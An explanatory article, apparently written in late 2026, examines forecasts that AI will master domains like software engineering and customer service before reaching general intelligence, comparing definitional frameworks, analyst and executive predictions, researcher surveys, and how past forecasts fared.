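# Forecasts that AI will look generally intelligent within limited domains before it is generally intelligent

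## What the forecast says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that matches people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree by decades about when such a system will exist. Some predict that within several years, AI will handle such a wide range of work in certain domains, such as software development and customer service, that it will look like AGI to the people who work there. They expect full general intelligence, which would adapt as people do, explain itself and behave ethically, to take a decade or longer.

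Analysts, researchers and company leaders all make versions of this forecast, with different dates and wording (the research firm Forrester, for instance, divides the road to AGI into stages). Underneath are three claims, and each can be true or false whatever happens to the others:

- Claim A: within several years AI will do most of the varied work of some domains.
- Claim B: that competence will stay uneven and will not add up to general intelligence.
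- Claim C: a general intelligence that is adaptable, explainable and ethical is at least a decade off.

Counting from October 2026, "several years" runs to about 2030 and "a decade" to 2036. A could fail because the products disappoint, and B and C would still hold. B could fail while A succeeds if the systems that master software soon master everything else. C is harder to judge because it joins three adjectives with "and", so it holds if any one of them doesn't apply. If an AI did every cognitive job but could not account for its decisions, C would still be true, although most people would say that AGI had arrived. Anyone who checks C in 2036 would therefore need to identify which of the three adjectives was missing.

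### Where the terms come from

Narrow AI is a system that is competent at one task or a few, such as a chess program. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom IBM credits with the phrase, recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already using it as the opposite of "strong AI". Goertzel disliked "strong AI", partly because it already had another meaning in philosophy. Around 2002 he needed a title for a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Some years later Goertzel learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article. He also concedes that "general" is problematic, since no real system will ever be good at everything. B and C would be trivially true if "general" meant good at everything.

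The definition of general intelligence can decide whether the forecast is right before any evidence comes in. IEEE's reference page *Artificial general intelligence* defines a general system as one that learns new skills efficiently and carries knowledge from one setting to another without retraining for each task. OpenAI's charter instead requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If they were right, the "general intelligence" in C already existed when the forecast was made.

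The dispute intensified again when OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026 and suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser collected objections in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, thinks a truly intelligent system should not need the whole internet to learn. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only things he could do himself, but faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Any date given for claim C therefore depends on the definition of AGI being used.

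Claim A concerns AI that is competent at most of the varied tasks within one field of work, including unfamiliar ones, but lacks the same competence outside it. Such a system would be more general than a chess program and less general than a person. Researchers have not settled on a name for this, but "domain-limited generality" is a fair one. A clear precedent is "broad generalization" in François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Chollet placed between skill at a single task and the generality that spans all human experience. He described it as "adaptation to unknown unknowns across a broad category of related tasks" and included real-world driving among his examples.

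Claim B is about jaggedness, which means performing some tasks at an expert level while failing at others that people find no harder. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment on knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues that first appeared in 2023. They observed that how hard a task looked to people did not indicate whether AI could do it.

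### The Levels of AGI grid

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid to separate how well a system performs from how general it is. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. The grid's rows measure performance, or how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its two columns measure generality, or the range of tasks on which the system reaches that standard.

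| Level | Standard | Narrow: a clearly scoped task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | none | Calculator software | Crowd work by people, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri; language models on short essays and simple coding | None |
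| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None |

The examples date from 2023. A September 2025 revision renamed level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", and still listed no system at Competent AGI or above.

Morris and colleagues rate a general system by the level it meets or exceeds on most cognitive tasks, regardless of its best results. In 2023, language models wrote simple code at the Competent level but were at the Emerging level in mathematics and factual accuracy. The group therefore rated them Emerging AGI overall and listed their coding skill separately under Competent Narrow AI.

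Suppose an AI could do nearly everything a software team does, as well as a very good engineer, but was very bad at planning a funeral. The grid's definitions would class it as Expert Narrow AI, alongside a grammar checker, because software work is still a scoped set of tasks. That classification leaves out the AI's breadth within software, which is the central point of claim A.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, objected that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for such systems, also records this criticism. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed a scale from G.0, no ability in any domain, to G.5, the full range of human cognitive tasks. G.2, "task domain mastery", covers a closely related set of tasks that share a structure and a type of objective, such as those done by Waymo's self-driving car.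 They rated ChatGPT-3.5 higher, at G.3, because it can translate, give advice and look things up. Yet on their separate autonomy scale, the car rates A.4 and the chatbot only A.2. People can leave the less general system alone to do a job, which is roughly the pattern that claim A predicts for office work. The fit with G.2 is loose, though, because fixing a bug and talking a client out of a bad idea do not share much structure. A whole software team's work probably falls between G.2 and G.3.

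*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (Zhang, Qi and Zhou, 2024) addressed the same gap by adding a "Broad" column to the grid. The column spans several domains, so it is wider than domain-limited generality. Its first stage is closer to it, combining expert performance in one domain (at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults) with general abilities that match or slightly exceed an unskilled person's.

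*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) treats the level of AGI as a floor with spikes of higher ability above it. It suggests that jagged systems might replace labour in particular sectors before reaching Expert AGI, but only if the floor across all skills is high enough, "perhaps at the 'Competent' level". The 2023 paper had described Competent AGI as the best match for many earlier conceptions of AGI. If the floor must be that high, the forecast's order is reversed, and AI would take over a domain only after reaching what many people used to mean by AGI. This condition is a tentative hypothesis with no data behind it yet, but it matters to the forecast because A and B both depend on whether a system can do one field's work well while remaining weak at most other things.

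The 2026 paper also contains a way to measure unevenness. Each task is scored by how many human standard deviations the model is above or below the human average, capped at three in either direction. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of these scores across all the tasks. In a worked example with only two tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, so J was 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 2.29 above the average on mathematics and 0.47 above it on the puzzles, so J fell to 0.91.

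Those numbers were meant to illustrate the method. J is also not quite the right measure for claim B, since a model could beat people at everything and still have a high J. Claim B requires a model to fall below the human level at some tasks, and in this tiny sample Gemini 3 Pro never did. Morris and colleagues nonetheless expect jaggedness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself to overcome its weak spots.

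B is also easier to argue for, because a critic can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. Showing that a system is an AGI takes a broad set of tests, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the grid, argues that existing tests neither cover the breadth of human cognition nor compare models robustly with people. A single failure should therefore count for little in B's favour unless the task is common and the failure persists.

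### Functional and technical AGI

In *Functional vs. Technical AGI* (2025), the writer Daniel Miessler favors a low threshold for AGI. He defines functional AGI as a system that can replace a knowledge worker of 2022, and technical AGI as one that can apply what it knows and learns to challenges it has never seen. He thinks functional AGI will probably come first, and that if technical AGI does, functional AGI will arrive with it. The worker's tasks he lists include onboarding, Zoom calls, writing code, testing other people's code, taking feedback and reporting to management. He argues that if a system does all this decently, it doesn't matter that 319 separate models are working behind the scenes to give an impression of generality, because somebody has still lost a job.

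Miessler predicts the order in which his two kinds of AGI will arrive but gives no dates, and the line between them is less clear than it looks. The same list includes changing direction when a project's scope changes, and he wants the system to cope with a workplace where tomorrow may not resemble yesterday. Both require some of the adaptability he reserves for technical AGI. How much the two kinds can differ depends on how much of a job is new from week to week, which varies considerably between jobs.

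### Five criteria for one domain

"AGI-like within a domain" needs a meaning that somebody could check. The definitions above supply five criteria.

The first is the range of tasks, since the system should do most kinds of work in the domain, not just the most frequent kind. The second is how it handles unfamiliar cases, which separates Chollet's broad generalization from a large stock of memorized answers. The third is reliability. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of AGI definitions, and the one from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus requires reliability. Morris and colleagues likewise held that a model that writes code but is not dependably correct does not yet perform well enough.

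The fourth criterion is the length of unaided work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest gauging it by how long the same task takes a person, which is the idea behind the "time horizon" that researchers now report for coding models. The fifth is the supervision that the work needs. Level A.4 of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale, which is adapted from the car industry's levels of driving automation, closely fits claim A. At that level, a system performs all tasks by itself in certain circumstances, and a human keeps oversight for the rest. Actual supervision can exceed what the work needs, because an employer may keep a person in charge for legal reasons long after the work has stopped requiring one.

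Take an imaginary team of eight that builds booking software for hotels, and an imaginary desk of forty that answers an airline's passengers. An AI that met the criteria would look something like this:

| Criterion | Software team | Customer-service desk |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks | Builds features, fixes bugs, reviews code, plans releases and settles requirements with hotel staff | Answers questions, changes bookings, pays refunds, calms angry callers and notices fraud |
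| Unfamiliar cases | Copes when a supplier withdraws a component and nobody has documented a replacement | Copes when a storm shuts an airport and callers' troubles fit no written policy |
| Reliability | Delivers working code on repeated attempts, without quietly damaging guests' records | Gives two passengers with the same problem the same correct answer |
| Length of unaided work | Carries through a change that would take an engineer two weeks | Finishes most calls in minutes, and follows a lost-luggage claim for a month |
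| Supervision needed | An engineer sets the goals and checks the few changes that the AI marks as risky | A supervisor takes the cases that the AI hands over and audits a sample of the others |

The two workplaces make different criteria hard to meet. Length hardly matters for a routine call, but it may be the hardest criterion for the software team. An AI can also do better on some criteria at the expense of others. For example, an airline could give its AI only seat changes, send every other call to a person, and report very high reliability with almost no supervision. A fair test therefore applies all five criteria to the same body of work, including the hard cases. The passing threshold is partly a matter of choice. Morris and colleagues declined to name the share of tasks that would make a system general, beyond guessing that it would be very high but short of 100%, while the threshold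 in Claim A is only "most".

### Why "appears" matters

A forecaster who predicts only that AI will appear generally intelligent in a domain claims much less than this. Whether it appears so depends on who is watching and which cases come up. A hotel manager who watches the AI fix forty ordinary bugs will reasonably conclude that it can do the job, and may not learn otherwise until the supplier withdraws that component. Morris and colleagues warn of this error, in which users see an AI's strongest abilities and overestimate its weakest ones. The Turing Test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, had already shown how easily people are fooled.

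The first half of the forecast, in its weakest form, has therefore already come true for some observers. Todd reported earlier in 2026, in *Do we already have AGI?*, that a growing number of people on X were applying the term AGI to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and to OpenAI's GPT 5.3. He argued that they were wrong under all four of the most prominent definitions, including one that scores models on ten cognitive abilities. Both sides could be describing the same systems accurately.

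The appearance of generality matters because, as Miessler rightly says, a worker who loses a job to an imitation of it has still lost the job. Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system can do, not how it does it, so a system that kept succeeding at unfamiliar work would meet their definition however it worked internally. They would not accept success on familiar work alone, so a serious test of claim A has to include cases that neither the developer nor the employer picked.

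## Predictions by analysts, researchers, company leaders and expert panels

### Forrester's four stages

Forrester made the prediction that comes closest to claim A. In August 2025 it defined AGI as software that can pursue goals on its own across domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expects AGI to arrive in four stages, which Forrester's *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?* lists:

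- Competent AGI works within one domain under supervision, carries out tasks that take several days, and criticizes and refines its own work.
- Independent AGI works across related domains with little oversight, negotiates priorities and builds systems for a whole department.
- Strategic AGI runs long initiatives in many domains, develops new knowledge and might even found businesses.
- Superintelligent AGI would surpass people in most intellectual work. Forrester considers its effects pure speculation and advises clients not to focus on it.

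Forrester expected the competent stage to arrive between 2026 and 2030. FutureCIO's *Artificial General Intelligence is advancing faster than expected, Forrester finds* (2025) reports that Forrester analyst Mike Gualtieri called AGI's long-term course uncertain but said AI systems would move towards competence and increasing independence over the next five years. This forecast includes claim A but not a ten-year wait.

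The term "competent AGI" can be confusing because Forrester and the Levels of AGI grid define it differently. On the grid, a competent AGI must be competent at most cognitive tasks. Forrester's version has to work in only one domain, under supervision, so it could still count as narrow AI on the grid. It is also hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition of AGI, which requires action across domains.

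In September 2026, Forrester announced that the competent stage had begun. It was responding to a dispute between Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and Gary Marcus. Huang had posted that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's Astra, and Marcus had replied that Huang offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* rates Astra on three abilities. Astra passed on tool-building because it wrote its own code libraries while playing the unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 test. It barely passed on self-learning because it loses whatever it learns when the run ends. Collaboration was the weakest. Current models can clarify a goal through conversation, though unreliably, but they don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a person's preferences over months.

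This is weak evidence that the stage has arrived. Competent AGI was meant to be effective in a specific domain and to carry out related tasks over days. Puzzle games are not part of most people's jobs, and Forrester's published scoring includes no result for work that lasts days. Forrester also said the stage had arrived a year earlier than anyone had thought possible, although its own forecast window opened in 2026. The original forecast may well prove right, but several days of someone's actual work would be a better test.

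### Gartner's two dates

The research firm Gartner has published both halves of the forecast, but in separate predictions. In March 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that by 2029 AI agents would resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention, cutting operating costs by 30%. In November 2025, it predicted in *Emerging Technology Watch* that AGI would not arrive for at least a decade and would probably need several breakthroughs beyond scaling up current technology. It expected progress by 2035, but no wide agreement that anyone had achieved AGI.

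Gartner's customer service prediction covers only common issues. Suppose these make up 70% of contacts at an airline's service desk. If AI resolves 80% of them, it handles 56% of all contacts, and people still handle the other 44%, which would include most of the unusual and difficult ones. Gartner's prediction for 2029 could therefore come true at a desk where the AI still fails the test of range. Gartner seems to expect something like this. In September 2025 it predicted that no Fortune 500 company would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028, because people would still have to handle nuanced situations (Gartner, 2025).

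Companies may also be slow to use what the models can do. Gartner (2026) found that only 17% of organizations had deployed AI agents by October 2026, although more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also expected companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. Cancelled projects delay the point at which AI does most of a domain's work, although they do not prove that the AI was incapable.

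Gartner had already given a distant date for AGI before the November answer. Its 2024 Hype Cycle, a yearly chart of how mature technologies are, put AGI more than ten years from mainstream adoption. BigDATAwire reported that in 2025 AGI moved backward on the chart and kept its label of ten years or more. This is a weaker claim than the November one because mainstream adoption can come long after invention.

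In Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence, 2024*, the analyst Pieter den Hamer explains the date by pointing to unreliability, lack of transparency and limited reasoning as obstacles to AGI. He doubts that more data or computing power will remove them, because deep learning is probabilistic. Transparency is close to "explainable" in claim C, and dated forecasts of AGI rarely mention it. Gartner mentions morality only as something people might one day attribute to an AGI, and its definition does not require an AGI to be ethical.

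Gartner's definition is also very demanding. It requires AI to match the skills of all people on all cognitive tasks, and Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* adds that the AI must learn and adapt by itself in both physical and virtual environments. A forecaster who uses such a strict definition can expect rapid progress and still predict a late date for AGI.

### What company leaders and researchers predict

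The earliest date for claim A comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. At Davos in January 2026, he projected that AI would handle most software engineering end to end in six to twelve months, or between July 2026 and January 2027, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). In the same month, Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code at Anthropic, said that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Cherny's figure covers only code generation. Somebody still has to work out what the customer wants, decide what to build and notice when the result is wrong, and "end to end" ought to include this work.

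Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects AGI to arrive within a couple of years and to be jagged, or uneven in ability. He said in 2026 that he was "70 to 80% there" in judging how close AGI was, R&D World reported. He said current models are already superhuman at tasks such as writing code but still struggle with some basic ones. He predicted that this unevenness would remain, but that the minimum level would rise until AI could do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Brockman thus agrees with claim B that ability will stay uneven, but he expects it to add up to general intelligence anyway.

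Huang had used an even lower threshold for AGI some months before his September post. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, by which he meant an agent that makes a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, came close to this forecast in October 2025, when he put AGI about a decade away. He was more pessimistic about the near term, saying that AI agents "just don't work", but he soon changed his mind about agents. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left about 80% of it to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He still found that the agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they sometimes wrote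 1,000 lines where 100 would do.

By February 2026 Karpathy was describing an agent that had built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes from plain-English instructions, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. He said that such agents still needed human direction, judgement and taste, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*. His reversal concerns programming, and general intelligence could still be as far off as he thought in October. But his error about agents shows how quickly even an expert's view of one domain can become outdated.

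More recently, in October 2026, Karpathy described a split between groups of users. In Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, he said a small group in highly technical fields can finish in weeks what used to take experienced professionals years. He estimated that about 20 million people use the best models professionally for programming and mathematics, and said most professionals still see only a modest benefit. If he is right, people in different offices could honestly give opposite answers about whether claim A has come true.

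### Hassabis's moving date and his critics

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast date for AGI more visibly than anyone else here. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* covers his latest forecast and some earlier ones. Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes at length what he said in January, and The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* reports on an April interview.

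| When Hassabis spoke | What he forecast | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Tom's Guide |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Marcus |
| April 2026 | A "very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | The Decoder |
| Around May 2026 | About 2030, give or take a year | 2029 to 2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028 to 2029 | Tom's Guide |

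Between January and October, the early end of Hassabis's forecast range moved three years closer and the late end moved seven years closer. The change may have been less steady than these figures suggest, because Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that outlets disagree about his earlier estimates. Hassabis has also admitted that he sometimes speaks urgently to make governments and economists take the subject seriously, so not every change necessarily reflects a new calculation.

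His definition is nearly as demanding as Gartner's. In January it required all human cognitive abilities, including the kind that produced general relativity or a new style of painting, as well as the physical skill of elite athletes. He said robotics was still "way off". In October the definition covered the full range of human cognition and included what he calls the Einstein Test, which checks whether a system trained only on knowledge from before 1911 can derive general relativity by itself. If he no longer counts athletic ability, some of the change in his date comes from an easier target. Otherwise, he has become far more optimistic about robots in nine months.

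Hassabis still shares much of the diagnosis behind claim B. He calls current systems "jagged intelligences" that can fail at elementary things when somebody rephrases a question. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, an interview published by Kantrowitz (2026), he said that AGI probably needed one or two more big breakthroughs, which he expects soon, in areas such as continual learning, memory and long-term planning.

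Marcus agrees with Hassabis's definition and with the date he gave in January, but rejects the dates given since. He thinks AGI will not arrive this decade. His main argument, which he has made since 1998, is that these systems often fail on problems that differ from their training data, and that more data will not fix this. He favours hybrid systems that combine different kinds of AI. His favourite example of good AI is DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structure of proteins. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error whose best-known essay championed computing power, has publicly praised Marcus's case against large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

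Marcus, one of the best-known critics of AI companies, therefore gives claim C less support than he first appears to. "Not this decade" allows AGI in 2032, and Hassabis's January forecast, which Marcus endorsed some months later, runs from 2031 to 2036. Almost all of that range falls before C's deadline of 2036, and AGI arriving then would make C false.

According to Hassabis, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, considers language models a dead end on the way to general intelligence. Hassabis himself thinks they will be a key component of AGI and leaves open whether they will be the only one. If LeCun is right, researchers need to develop a different kind of system, which makes the long wait in C more plausible. It would weaken claim A less, since language models could still be excellent programmers without leading to AGI.

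### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It conducted its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

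The main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents estimated the year by which this would have a 50% chance of having happened:

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Even so, the forecast date of 2042 is later than any date Hassabis or Amodei has given, and it fits claim C.

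In the same survey, the wording of the question changed the date by far more than eight years of progress did. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2098, which is 56 years later than the date for every task. This is very odd, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. The group could not fully explain the difference and thought that the definitions and framing of the questions might account for part of it. One plausible guess is that "every task" makes people think of tests and products, whereas "every occupation" makes them think of priests, judges and kindergarten teachers.

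AI Impacts thinks its sample also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew names. The answers were 21 months old when the group published them, and they predate the agents that changed Karpathy's mind.

In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

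| Answer | Share of the 103 researchers |
|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Impossible | 3.9% |

About two thirds of respondents therefore thought that AGI existed or would exist within five years, yet 52.4% of all respondents believed that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. At least 18% must therefore combine short timelines with a belief that something basic is missing, much as Hassabis does. The poll had only 103 respondents, so 22.3% is 23 people, and the results can't support fine distinctions. They do suggest that claim C is a minority view when AGI is defined as matching a well-trained person rather than all of humanity's talents.

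### When AI companies could do without programmers

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI agents speed up AI research and AGI arrives in 2027. The group also makes regular forecasts about software that are directly relevant to claim A. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a milestone called the Automated Coder, which is reached when a company working on AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

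The milestone concerns whether a company would keep AI or its engineers if it could have only one. A company could choose AI and still gain a great deal from having both, so AI need not do everything engineers do to reach the milestone. The milestone also applies to companies at the leading edge of AI, whose work may suit AI better than work on a small hotel chain's booking software would.

In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Their method starts from the time horizons that the evaluation group METR measures for coding models. Newer data led them to shorten their estimates of how long these horizons take to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success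 rate, from three years of human work to one. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling this change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

The judgement is also hard to check. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, and the answer can change the forecast enormously.

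They now prefer to start from uplift, how much faster AI makes the engineers at these companies. The method takes the extra speed, estimates how often it doubles, and projects that growth forward to the level of an Automated Coder. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed would be 0.5. Two doublings would bring it to 2, making the engineers three times as fast as without AI. Uplift is closer to real work than a test is, but it is hard to measure. The August update shortened the group's timelines only slightly.

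*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) made a larger change on 10 November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The update predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given the milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

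The new date depends heavily on an uncertain estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and a rate of 1.3 would leave much less to explain. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the conclusion. The forecast is still a serious problem for claim C, because AI research is the one domain where success could make AI succeed sooner in all the others.

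### Which forecasts came true

Cautious forecasters have recently been less accurate than bold ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Many came from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

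AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 12 widely publicized predictions. By August 2026, one had come true, four had failed, and seven were still undecided. The table combines results from both sources.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Result | Assessed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | Most LEAP forecasters | Early: reached in April 2026 | Todd |
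| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | Early: 53% by the end of 2025 | Todd |
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | Early: 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 | Todd |
| AI assistance with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | Too low: 5.7% | Todd |
| Annualized revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | Early: $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
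| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Not named | Came true | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI writes 90% of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete by 2021 | Geoffrey Hinton | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |

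The largest surprise was in mathematics. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Experts may need several years to validate it, but Todd notes that AI had solved hundreds of less famous open problems by October. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted this, and Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". Marcus was more accurate in predicting that GPT-5 would disappoint, as it drew considerable criticism when OpenAI released it.

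Most of the forecasts that came true early were about test scores in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. Several of the failed forecasts said AI would take over a role that people perform, such as radiology. Todd also points out that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now. Critics of claim A would predict roughly this pattern, in which AI's abilities grow much faster than its use at work. However, five verdicts are too few to establish it, especially when they cover only the most prominent predictions, which may be the most likely to fail.

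AI did not write 90% of the world's code by the end of 2025, as the ledger records. But within a few weeks of that deadline, Cherny was claiming almost 100% for Anthropic, so Amodei's prediction came true roughly on time at one unusual company. Todd suggests a rule of thumb that when a leader predicts something within six months, it will take six to eighteen. If Amodei's January 2026 window stretches by the same factor, AI will handle most software engineering between July 2026 and January 2029. Even the end of that range is within the "several years" of claim A.

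*AI 2027* had a mixed record too. In February 2026 its authors judged that progress had run at about two thirds of the scenario's pace, and they moved their AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, Observer reported. By August they put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. The scenario underestimated revenue, giving the largest AI company an annualized $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Observer credits *AI 2027* with predicting that agents would succeed unevenly. Agents improved enormously at research and coding, while a shopping feature that OpenAI tested with Walmart produced poor results.

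Customer service has no comparable track record of forecasts yet, because Gartner's predictions are for 2028 and 2029. Most of the evidence that forecasters underestimate AI therefore comes from mathematics and software, and it does not show that they underestimate AI in call centres by as much.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

Some of these forecasters would agree about nearly every fact and still disagree about AGI because they define it differently. Forrester says AGI has arrived, by which it means supervised work in one domain, while Gartner says AGI is at least ten years away and means all the skills of all people. Both predictions could be right. The same is true of Huang, whose standard is a viral app, and Marcus, who insists on human creativity. If two sides agree on whether a particular AI will succeed at a particular job in a particular year, they are disagreeing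 only about the word.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same definition of general intelligence. LeCun, Marcus and Hassabis disagree about whether language models can form the core of a general system. Forecasters also disagree about whether researchers can give AI continual learning within a few years. Hassabis and Gartner use similarly strict definitions and agree that breakthroughs are missing, but their dates differ by at least six years because they expect research to move at different speeds.

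The most important factual dispute for the forecast is how long AI will take to get from mastering one domain to general intelligence. Gartner expects AI to resolve most common customer service issues by 2029 and expects nobody to have clearly achieved AGI by 2035, a gap of six years or more. Amodei predicts a much shorter gap. According to Free Press Journal, he said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years. That would be January 2028 at the latest, only about a year after his date for software. He still expects AI to master the single domain first, as the forecast does.

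The automated researchers that the AI Futures Project describes could shorten the gap by working on the breakthroughs that Hassabis says are missing. Thousands of them would help enormously if the missing ideas can be tested quickly on a computer. But much of the work would still be slow, however many researchers there were, if continual learning has to be tested over months in real workplaces or if AGI has to include robots.

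## Theoretical reasons why some domains would come first

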